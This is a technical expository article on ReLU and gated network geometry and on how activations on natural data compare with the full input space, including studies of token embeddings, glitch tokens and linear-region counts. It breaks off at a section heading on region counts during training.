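# Neural network behaviour on natural data and over the full input space

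## Piecewise-linear networks and the two domains on which they can be studied

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function gives useful outputs on a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. The function takes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and gives an output for every vector of the right length, including those that nothing in the world would produce. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels that can be written as a list of 784 numbers. A network trained on these images also gives an output for a list of 784 random numbers, which looks like television static when displayed as an image.

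The input space of a network, or of one layer inside it, is the set of all vectors it accepts. Natural data are inputs drawn from a stated distribution of real images or text, and they occupy a small part of that space. Researchers can study what a trained network computes over the whole space or only at and around the data. The difference is easiest to see in networks built from rectified linear units, because their piecewise-linear geometry can be described exactly.

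### Units, activation patterns and linear regions

A hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. If w is the vector of weights, x the vector of inputs and b the bias, the result is the pre-activation z = w·x + b. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. For a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is max(0, z), so the unit outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs, and a deep network passes the outputs of one layer to the next.

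Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would collapse into a single affine function, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector. ReLU prevents the collapse, but only just. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, write the ReLU as a switch times its input: 1·z if z is positive, 0·z otherwise. A network with one hidden layer then becomes

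f(x) = V D (Wx + b) + c,

where W and b hold the hidden units' weights and biases, V and c belong to the output layer, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are on. D depends on x, but only through that on/off list, the activation pattern. Among inputs that share a pattern, D is constant and the whole expression multiplies out to one affine function of x. Further layers change nothing in the argument. Each contributes its own matrix of ones and zeros, and a fixed pattern fixes them all.

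A unit in the first layer switches where w·x + b = 0, which is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three and a hyperplane in general. These boundaries cut the input space into pieces with flat sides. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe how to find the piece around any given input. Their method runs the network on the input, records which units are on, and multiplies out the matrices to get the affine function. It then collects the inequalities under which the pattern holds, each requiring one unit's z to be positive or negative, and these define a convex polytope. Boundaries of units in later layers are straight inside each piece and bend where they cross a boundary from an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, use this geometry to reconstruct a network's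 weights from its outputs.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear (the literature says "linear" to mean "affine"). Regions usually coincide with activation patterns, and people often treat the two as the same thing. But Rolnick and Körding point out that if some inputs turn off an entire layer, several neighbouring patterns can give the same affine function. Counting patterns can therefore overstate the number of regions.

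### A layer with two inputs and three units

Take two inputs, x and y, and three ReLU units:

- unit A computes max(0, x), with weight vector (1, 0) and bias 0;
- unit B computes max(0, y), with weight vector (0, 1) and bias 0;
- unit C computes max(0, x + y − 1), with weight vector (1, 1) and bias −1.

Let the output be f = A + B − 2C. The three boundaries are the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. They are in general position, which in the plane means no two are parallel and no three meet at a point.

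Pascanu and colleagues count regions by adding one line at a time. An empty plane is one region, and the first line splits it into two. The second line crosses the first once, which divides the second line into two segments. Each segment cuts a region in two, so there are now four regions. The third line crosses both others, so it has three segments and adds three regions, for a total of seven. Three units have eight conceivable on/off patterns, so one is missing. C cannot be on while A and B are both off, because two numbers that are zero or less cannot add up to more than 1.

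| Units on | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| A | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x |
| B | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | y |
| A, B | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x + y |
| A, C | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − 2y |
| B, C | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − 2x − y |
| A, B, C | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y |

Now suppose the data all lie on a horizontal segment, with y = ½ and x between −1 and ¼. Unit A switches on when x rises above zero. Unit B stays on, with a pre-activation of ½, and unit C stays off, with a pre-activation between −1.5 and −0.25. The data fall in two of the seven regions, and on the data the network computes ½ + max(0, x).

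Deleting C and replacing B with a constant would not change the output on any of those inputs. Changing C's output weight from −2 to −200 would not change it either, but at (1, 1) the original network outputs 0 and the network with the new weight outputs −198. Two networks that agree exactly on the data can therefore differ by any amount elsewhere.

The number of regions the data pass through depends on their shape as well as their extent. The segment would cross two boundaries and pass through three regions if it were extended infinitely in both directions. A tilted line that crosses all three boundaries at different points passes through four regions, the most any straight line can reach. A large circle around the central triangle passes through the six regions outside it. A curve with enough bends can pass through all seven.

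Data confined to a bounded area can still reach every region. Pascanu and colleagues prove that any arrangement of hyperplanes can be shrunk and shifted until all its regions overlap a given ball. Data that filled a disc could therefore meet all seven regions if the weights put the triangle inside the disc. Where the boundaries fall relative to the data depends on the trained weights and has to be measured.

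The example also has a second space, that of the hidden vectors (A, B, C). On the data these vectors have the form (max(0, x), ½, 0). Over all inputs the layer produces many more, and Montúfar and colleagues define this larger set as the activations that a layer can reach from any possible input. In the example, this set is a folded two-dimensional sheet in a three-dimensional space. The vector (0, 0, 1) is not on the sheet, since it needs the missing eighth pattern, but the output layer still returns −2 if an experimenter writes that vector in by hand. The later layers of a network therefore have an output for natural activations, for other reachable activations and for vectors that no input produces.

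### Smooth and gated units in language models

According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 moved to the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU. Much interpretability work has been done on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The paper derives this as the average output of a random switch that passes the input z through with probability Φ(z) and outputs zero otherwise. The sigmoid linear unit, or SiLU, replaces Φ(z) with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

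GELU and SiLU both approach ReLU at the extremes, but GELU does so faster. For positive z, the gap between GELU and z is at most e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), a bound derived in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020). At z = 3, GELU gives 2.996 and SiLU gives 2.858; at z = −3, they give −0.004 and −0.142. Between the extremes, neither is much like a switch, since both have a slope of one half at zero and dip below zero for negative z. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) report a minimum for SiLU of about −0.28, near z = −1.28, in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*.

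A network of smooth units such as GELUs has no exact linear regions, and the on/off description is a good approximation only when most pre-activations are far from zero. If nearly all of a GELU unit's pre-activations on English web text are above 3 or below −3, the unit is effectively a switch on that text. If they stay between −1 and 1, calling the unit "on" whenever its pre-activation is positive imposes a threshold that the function does not have. The choice of inputs therefore affects how well the on/off description fits, even before any patterns are counted.

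Newer models differ even more from ReLU networks. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested gated layers, in which each hidden unit has two weight vectors, w and v, and outputs an activation function of w·x multiplied by the linear value v·x. When the activation function is SiLU, the design is called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that Gemma-2 has the same structure but uses GELU instead of SiLU.

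When such a gate is firmly on, the unit's output is close to (w·x)(v·x), which is quadratic in x. Shazeer's experiments included a version with a ReLU in the gate. In that version, the gates still divide the input space along hyperplanes and an "off" unit still outputs exactly zero, but within the region for each activation pattern the layer is quadratic rather than affine. The same is true of squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which the Nemotron-3 architecture uses according to *Training nGPT* (2026). An exact result about linear regions therefore applies to a current language model only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for units that are off than for units that are on.

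### The transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins with one vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In each transformer block, attention and an MLP layer both add to the stream. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then adds the weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors to the current token's vector. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times the stream's dimension, applies the nonlinearity to each unit and projects the result back. A normalisation step rescales the vector before attention and again before the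 MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations. Llama-style models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

Attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies input-dependent weights by input-dependent vectors and normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the input. So a transformer is not a piecewise-linear function of its token vectors, even if its MLP layers use ReLU. Within such a transformer, the description in terms of linear regions is exact only for a single MLP layer as a function of its input vector.

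Normalisation also limits which vectors can reach an MLP layer. Ferrando and colleagues describe LayerNorm geometrically as projecting a vector onto a hyperplane and then rescaling it onto a sphere. The learned scale and shift can only stretch and move that sphere, so most vectors in the MLP layer's input space never reach the layer, whatever the text. "The whole input space" could therefore mean every vector the layer's formula accepts or every vector the rest of the model could deliver, and a claim about one need not hold for the other.

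### A descriptive question and a methodological one

The descriptive question is whether activation patterns and outputs on natural data differ from those over the whole space. Counting regions answers part of it. For m units and n inputs in general position, the line-by-line argument generalises to give C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) regions. With 8 units and 2 inputs, that is 37 regions out of 256 conceivable patterns. The trading firm Jane Street plots such a case on its blog, with only 32 of the 37 regions inside the plotted window. With 3,072 units and 768 inputs, the dimensions of the MLP layers in Shazeer's baseline model, the sum is about 2^2487 if the units have biases. A corpus of ten trillion tokens gives such a layer fewer than 2^44 input vectors, so natural text leaves nearly all the regions empty, as would any other sample of that size.

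The fact that natural data miss most regions is therefore not very informative. Studies need to measure whether the regions the data do visit are unusual, such as whether particular units stay on or off far more than they do elsewhere, whether the boundaries are closer together or further apart near the data, and whether the affine functions there are of a different kind. Each comparison needs a second distribution to represent the rest of the input space. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space, so researchers have to choose one, and Gaussian noise, shuffled pixels and random tokens may well give different answers.

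Which domain an analysis should use depends on its purpose, so facts about patterns do not settle the question. Sattelberg and colleagues remark that polytopes outside the region where the data lie may not be meaningful for the inputs the network is given, and that some inside that region may be too small to contain a single data point. For someone who wants to explain the network's behaviour on those inputs, this is a reason to leave such polytopes out. Rolnick and Körding wanted to recover the weights themselves, so their algorithm samples long line segments far from the origin, where boundaries are less crowded and easier to tell apart. In the example above, no method of that sort could recover unit C from the horizontal segment alone, because C contributes nothing to any output there.

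A researcher can believe that a network behaves very differently on and off its data and still want to study it off the data. A safety engineer worried about strange inputs would do that, and a larger difference would give them a stronger reason. A researcher who finds no great difference may still restrict an analysis to the data, because those are the inputs the explanation has to cover. A difference between the domains leads to error when someone draws a conclusion about one from measurements made in the other. In the example, a person who switches C on by hand and sees the output fall has learned something true about the network's weights, but they would be wrong to conclude that C helps to determine the output on the data.

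## What natural data means for a language model

An image classifier accepts any list of numbers of the right length, but a language model accepts only tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table learned during training, and computes every later activation from those vectors. Most of the vectors that its layers could process therefore never arise from any input, and some that do arise come only from strings that nobody would write.

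### Four sets of vectors

The smallest GPT-2 model has a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. At any layer of that stream, four sets of vectors matter:

- all vectors of 768 numbers, any of which an experimenter can write into the stream by hand;
- reachable activations, which some string of tokens produces when the model runs unmodified;
- natural activations, which arise from text drawn from a stated distribution, such as English Wikipedia;
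- the data manifold, a smooth low-dimensional surface near which the natural activations may lie.

Natural activations are a subset of reachable activations, which are a subset of all vectors. The manifold does not fit this nesting, because a smooth surface contains infinitely many points and only finitely many activations are reachable. Nearly all of the manifold would therefore consist of vectors that no string produces.

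GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 at a time, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length strings. It adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so only 50,257 × 1,024, or about 51 million, different vectors can enter the first block. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. Attention then mixes in earlier tokens, so the number of possible vectors grows with the length of the string.

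Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different strings almost always give different vectors. For two fixed strings, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one parameter setting that gives the two strings different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent does not move the parameters into the set where it is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two different strings with the same vector.

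The proof needs smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and numbers of unlimited precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, a vector of 768 numbers has 2^12,288 possible values, or about 10^3,699. There are more full-length strings than that, so some strings must share a vector, although a few billion comparisons would be unlikely to find such a pair.

The same paper gives an exact test of reachability that requires the activations at every position. The algorithm tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, applied the test to steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation, whether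 the steering vector is random or the usual kind, the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. On three models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the search recovered every prompt from unmodified activations. With steered activations it failed at the first token every time, although the nearest candidates gave the original prompt in most cases and deviated slightly from it in the rest.

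Unreachability in this exact sense is a very weak finding. Reachable activations are isolated points, so almost any change to one, however small, gives an unreachable one. The theorem therefore applies equally to a random change in the sixth decimal place, which would not affect the model's behaviour. Experimenters usually need to know how close steered activations come to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

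### What an MLP layer can receive

The LayerNorm step before an MLP layer, as noted earlier, puts the layer's input on a stretched and shifted sphere. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, writes the step as

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, g and β are the learned scale and shift, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

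This example uses the vector (1, 2, 6) and leaves out g, β and ε. Subtracting the mean, 3, gives (−2, −1, 3), and dividing by the standard deviation gives about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), which has length √3. The vectors (10, 20, 60) and (101, 102, 106) give exactly the same result. Every vector of three numbers maps to a point on the same circle, unless its entries are all equal.

In d dimensions the circle becomes a sphere of dimension d − 2 and radius √d, according to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026). For a stream of 768 numbers, the sphere has 766 dimensions. With RMSNorm it has one more, and under either normalization the learned scale turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. The constant ε pulls vectors slightly inside the surface, but Riechers shows that most stay very close to it when ε has its usual value of 10^−5.

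This limits each hidden unit's pre-activation. For a unit with weights w and bias b, let c = w·β + b, and let p be the vector g ⊙ w with its mean subtracted. The pre-activation then lies between c − √d‖p‖ and c + √d‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the length of p. If c is larger than √d‖p‖, the pre-activation is positive for every vector that normalisation can produce. The unit's switching boundary then misses the ellipsoid, although a count of linear regions over the full 768-dimensional space would still include it.

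Where an experimenter intervenes matters for the same reason. Editing the residual stream can move the next MLP layer's input to any point on its ellipsoid, but not off it. Doubling the length of a residual vector hardly changes that input, but it makes everything that later layers add smaller relative to the vector. Overwriting the MLP layer's input after normalisation can move it off the ellipsoid.

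### The manifold hypothesis and its test on token embeddings

Natural activations occupy only part of that ellipsoid, and many researchers expect that part to be simple. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the classical manifold hypothesis as the claim that high-dimensional observations concentrate near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface if the surface can bend enough, so the hypothesis rules something out only if it also limits the surface's dimension and curvature.

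*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025) turned the hypothesis into a statistical test. The test measures how the number of data points in a ball around a given point grows with the ball's radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2^k on a k-dimensional manifold. A plot of log count against log radius should therefore be a straight line with slope k.

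The null hypothesis is that the line stays straight around a given token, up to a radius that depends on how much curvature the test allows. A significant change in slope rejects it. The looser fibre bundle hypothesis allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, and only a rise in slope rejects it. The slope would fall on a long thin strip, for example, which looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away.

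Robinson and colleagues applied both tests to every token embedding in four models, with a significance threshold of 0.001. The preprint gives these results:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

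The last column gives the number of rejections expected by chance if the null hypothesis were true everywhere and the p-values were not corrected for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, but the preprint does not describe the correction. Without one, the counts for the manifold test would be close to chance, and the evidence would rest on the few smallest p-values. Those remain significant after multiplication by the number of tokens. GPT-2's smallest p-value rises from about 3 × 10^−8 to 0.0015, and those of the other three models rise to 0.01 or less. One genuine violation refutes the claim that all the embeddings form a single well-behaved manifold, but it does not show that the typical token is irregular.

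The dimension estimates also suggest that the tokens do not lie on a single manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. The estimated dimension near a GPT-2 token has a lower quartile of 20 and an upper quartile of 531. However, a rejection can also occur when the surface is a manifold but curves sharply. The two cases are hard to tell apart because Robinson and colleagues chose the maximum radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

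All of this concerns the embedding table, whose rows don't depend on context. Most claims about natural activations concern vectors in later layers. Robinson and colleagues note that the space of individually embedded tokens differs from the embedding of a whole sequence. They argue that context cannot permanently remove the irregularities, and they prove that the irregularities persist in the output of a "generic" transformer if enough output tokens are collected. Neither result is a measurement of a particular trained model's hidden states.

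Measurements so far suggest that hidden states have low dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates 15 to 22 dimensions and low curvature for the hidden states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) estimates 20 to 25 dimensions for the paths that hidden states follow during reasoning. Both are preprints without independent replication. Dimension estimators also return a number whether or not the data form a manifold, and an average can hide wide variation. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) criticises such averaging and finds that the local dimension varies from state to state in a network trained to play a game.

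In response to Robinson and colleagues, *Revisiting Anisotropy* assumes only that each small neighbourhood of embeddings can be approximated by a smooth surface. This is enough for local calculations, but it doesn't define a single surface that an activation could lie on or off after an intervention. Distance from a sample of natural activations is a safer measure because it can be estimated without knowing what shape those activations form.

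### Estimating how close a vector is to natural activations

Every estimator starts from a sample, for instance the activations at one layer on 100,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. The simplest estimator measures the distance from a vector to the nearest activation in the sample. A natural vector may still be far from every sampled activation, because covering a high-dimensional surface densely takes a very large sample. On a k-dimensional surface, halving the typical gap between samples takes 2^k times as many of them, so at 20 dimensions the 100,000 would have to grow to about 100 billion. The spacing also differs between directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares the distance to the eight nearest neighbours with the overall distance between vectors, and finds consistently different ratios in three subspaces of the residual stream.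 A single distance over the whole vector combines these subspaces and hides the differences between them.

Mahalanobis distance summarises the sample by its mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and measures a vector x by

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m).

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary little. For 768 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 295,296 separate entries to estimate, and with fewer than 769 samples the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even with perfect estimates, D² can miss unusual activations. If natural activations were exactly Gaussian, D² would average 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. Moving a vector by five standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25 to D² on average, which is less than its ordinary variation. The mean itself gets the best possible score, zero, although hardly any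 natural vector would be near it. The same problem arises if the data form a ring, because the mean is then in the empty centre.

Local principal components can follow a curved shape. The method takes the natural activations nearest to a vector, fits a flat plane along the directions in which they vary most, and scores the vector by its distance from the plane. A hundred neighbours span at most 99 directions, so a new natural vector will usually extend into some of the other 669 just because the sample was small. More neighbours would help, but they come from further away, where the surface may have curved. The score also doesn't measure movement within the plane, so a vector can move well beyond the data without its score increasing.

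A generative model trained on natural activations, such as a diffusion model, can in principle represent curves, clusters and holes together. It estimates probability density, or provides a denoising step whose size indicates how unusual a vector is. But training constrains the model only near the training data. Further away, it extrapolates and can assign high density to vectors unlike any it was trained on. Researchers who use such models to pull steered activations back towards natural ones rely on the same extrapolation.

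Any of these scores means little until a researcher compares it with scores for fresh natural activations from the same layer and distribution. An unusual score does not necessarily mean that an experiment is misleading, so researchers must separately test how well the scores detect misleading experiments.

### Midpoints, typos, code and glitch tokens

The midpoint of two token embeddings is unreachable because no token has that embedding, but most of the estimators would still accept it. It is half as far from either token as the tokens are from each other, so a nearest-neighbour score may rate it as closer to the data than real tokens are. Under the Gaussian assumption, its D² averages 384, about ten standard deviations below the average for real tokens, so a detector that flags only large distances would not flag it.

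Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, report that language models give an embedding interpolated between two tokens a meaning different from that of either token. In a related experiment, they gave Llama-3-8B a sentence containing "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. They then gradually reduced the weight of the "apple" tokens in attention, which created inputs that no string could produce. As the weight fell, the model's most likely answer went from four to three, then two, then one.

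Typos and code are easily reachable, but whether they are natural depends on the reference distribution. Misspellings are common in web comments and rare in edited news. Code is off-distribution for a sample of Wikipedia articles even if the model was trained on billions of lines of it, so an estimator fitted to that sample would flag activations that the model routinely produces. The estimator's score measures distance from the researcher's sample, and it reflects distance from the training data only to the extent that the two match.

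Random token strings are also reachable, but they are not natural under any ordinary distribution of text. There are about 1.3 × 10^14 strings of three GPT-2 tokens, so a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain less than 8% of them. Each embedding in a random string is still ordinary on its own, and the vectors become unusual only once attention has combined them.

Some token strings cannot come from typed text. A tokenizer splits text by fixed rules, and some tokens in its vocabulary never result from this process. A researcher can still feed their IDs to the model directly, producing activations that a user could not produce by typing. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such tokens by converting each token to text and tokenizing that text again. In the open model OLMo, they found more than 200 tokens, made of spaces and line breaks, that did not reappear.

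Land and Bartolo mainly studied under-trained or "glitch" tokens, which a user can usually type. Developers often build a tokenizer on one dataset and train the model on another, so a username that was frequent in the first may hardly appear in the second. If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, the input embedding of an unseen token receives no useful updates, and weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, pulls it towards zero. A short input embedding therefore suggests that the token is under-trained. For models with a shared table, Land and Bartolo measured the angle between each embedding and the average embedding of tokens known to be unused.

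They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. This confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 XL, 200 of 999 in GPT-J and 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in those data.

In a model that adds no position vector, the normalisation before the first attention layer scales up a short embedding to the standard length unless it is almost exactly zero, so that layer receives a vector whose direction training has barely shaped. The same typed word can also be off-distribution for one model and not for another with an identical vocabulary. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 all use GPT-2's tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed the well-known token "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained only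 in GPT-J and Phi-2.

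## Linear regions near the data and far from it

The earlier formula for the number of linear regions covers only a single layer. In a deeper network, where the boundaries bend, the number depends on the weights. Researchers have worked out the largest possible number, the number to expect from random weights and, for small networks, the number after training. A few have also studied where the boundaries lie relative to the data. Nearly all the measurements come from small fully connected networks or image classifiers, and only one of the studies below involved a language model.

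### The largest number of regions and the usual number

The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, as a network with a single input shows. Give each layer two ReLU units and let it compute

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, the first layer's output g rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second identical layer's output rises and falls twice, once while g rises and once while g falls, so the two layers together produce four straight pieces. Ten such layers of two units each produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21.

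This only works with carefully chosen weights. Halving the output weights to 1 and −2 lowers the peak of g to ½. From the second layer on, the unit that needs an input above ½ never switches on, so each layer passes its input through unchanged. The ten layers together then compute a function with two linear pieces instead of 1,024.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions to expect when nobody has chosen the weights for this purpose. They count activation regions, which are sets of inputs that share an activation pattern. Take a network with N hidden units, n inputs and one output. They prove that in any large enough cube C,

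E[number of regions in C] / volume(C) ≤ (TN)^n / n!  if N ≥ n,

and that the expected number per unit volume is at most 2^N if N ≤ n. Depth does not appear in the bound. The expectation is over random weights and biases, and the theorem assumes that:

- no two connections share a weight, and the weights have a joint probability density;
- the biases of any k units have a joint density, given all the other parameters, that never exceeds C_bias^k;
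- at every input x, for every unit's pre-activation z and every m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m.

The constant T depends only on C_bias and C_grad.

In the simplest case, a network with one input, two neighbouring regions meet where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. The pre-activation is h(x) + b, where b is the unit's own bias, with density ρ. Averaged over b, the number of crossings between x = s and x = t is the integral of |h′(x)|·ρ(−h(x)) over that interval. The expected value of this integral is at most C_grad·C_bias·(t − s), so N units produce at most 1 + N·C_grad·C_bias·(t − s) regions on average. A unit can cross zero many times only if its pre-activation swings widely, which takes large gradients, or if its bias happens to fall in the narrow range where small swings cross zero. In the ten-layer example, the slope doubles with each layer and reaches 1,024.

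The theorem limits the number of regions during training only if C_grad and C_bias stay moderate, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. It is also uninformative about the full input space of a small image network. For a network with 96 hidden units and MNIST's 784 inputs, the bound is 2^96 regions per unit volume, which is just the number of conceivable on/off patterns. Lines and planes through the input space are more useful, because n is then effectively 1 or 2. Hanin and Rolnick's unproven rule of thumb is that the whole line or plane should contain about N^n/n! regions, as it would for a single layer. With 96 units, this gives about 96 regions on a line and 4,608 on a plane.

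They then trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on MNIST and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed close to 96 throughout training. Randomising some of the labels, so that the network had to memorise them, raised the final count only slightly. They also trained networks for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data, to memorise random labels for points in a plane. These networks gained more regions, but the total remained within a small multiple of 4,608.

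Counting the boundaries along an infinite line does not show where they are. At the start of training, most of them were probably nowhere near the images. Hanin and Rolnick drew the initial biases with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the first-layer weights with a variance of 2/784. A line through the origin along a unit vector u meets the boundary of a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b at distance |b|/|w·u| from the origin. Half of these distances are below about 0.02, while a typical MNIST image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, is about 9 units from the origin. Each first-layer boundary crosses the line once wherever it lies, so training could move all of them from the origin to the data without changing their contribution to the count.

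### Boundaries on a surface of data

Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, consider only the places where boundaries meet the data. They assume that the data lie on a smooth m-dimensional manifold M in an n-dimensional input space. A boundary usually has n − 1 dimensions and meets M in a set of m − 1 dimensions, so it cuts a curve at points and a surface along curves. For a network with random weights and biases, the expected total size of these cuts is

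E[vol(B ∩ M)] = Σ_z ∫_M E[ ‖P_x ∇z(x)‖ · ρ_z(x) · 1_z(x) ] dx.

The sum runs over the hidden units z. P_x is the projection onto the tangent space of M at x, the flat space that touches M there. ρ_z(x) is the density of z's bias at the value that puts its boundary at x, and 1_z(x) is one if active units connect z to the output and zero otherwise. The full theorem also covers the places where k boundaries meet, using the k-dimensional volume that their projected gradients span.

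The formula extends the one-input calculation by replacing |h′(x)| with the projected gradient. An input confined to M can move only in tangent directions, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to M doesn't affect whether the unit switches. In the three-unit example at the start, the data lie on a horizontal segment. Unit B has gradient (0, 1), which projects to zero, so B never switches along the segment. Unit C has gradient (1, 1), of length √2, but its projection onto the segment has length 1.

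From this formula Tiwari and Konidaris derive an upper limit on the density of boundaries in M and a lower limit on the average distance to the nearest one:

E[distance from x to the nearest boundary] ≥ C_(M,κ) / (C_grad · C_bias · C_M · N),

where x is a random point of M. They measure the distance along M, so it is the length of a path on which every input still belongs to the data. The distance theorem also requires M to have a finite diameter and limits how fast the volume of a ball in M grows with its radius. C_(M,κ) depends on the curvature and on both dimensions. The N in the denominator is what one would expect if each unit puts roughly one boundary on each unit length of a curve, since the typical gap is then about 1/N.

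The constant C_M is meant to capture how the shape of the manifold shrinks gradients, and is defined as the largest norm of the projection onto the tangent space. But an orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector and leaves tangent vectors unchanged, so its norm is always 1 and C_M is the same for every manifold. The shape can still matter in the exact formula, through the lengths of the individual projected gradients, but C_M does not account for this in the two limits.

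Tiwari and Konidaris trained networks with 26 hidden units to predict a sine wave along a circle and along a tractrix, a curve with a cusp. Over 20 runs, the number of regions on each curve started near 26 and stayed comparable to it, with more on the tractrix than on the circle. They attribute the difference to C_M, but C_M as they define it cannot explain it. They also placed the circle in input spaces of increasing dimension, and the number of regions on it did not grow. This fits the theory well, because the density on a curve should depend on the dimension of the curve, not that of the surrounding space.

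In their last experiment, Tiwari and Konidaris compared the density of linear regions on and off the data manifold. They trained a network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units on MetFaces, a collection of faces from paintings, with random labels. StyleGAN, an image generator trained on the same collection, generated pairs of faces and a series of 100 images that gradually turned one face into the other. The researchers treated the path through these images as lying on the manifold. The straight line between the same two faces blends them pixel by pixel and leaves the manifold. Linear regions were less dense on the path through the faces than on the straight line.

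This measures the difference between the two domains directly, but it is weak evidence. The network was small and was trained on random labels, so it had nothing to learn about faces. Tiwari and Konidaris report the result only as a plot of log densities. The comparison may also depend on the lengths of the two routes. Both routes have the same endpoints, so a unit that is on at one end and off at the other has to switch at least once along each route. If density means regions per unit length, the longer route through the faces would have a lower density even if both routes crossed the same number of boundaries.

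### Region counts during training

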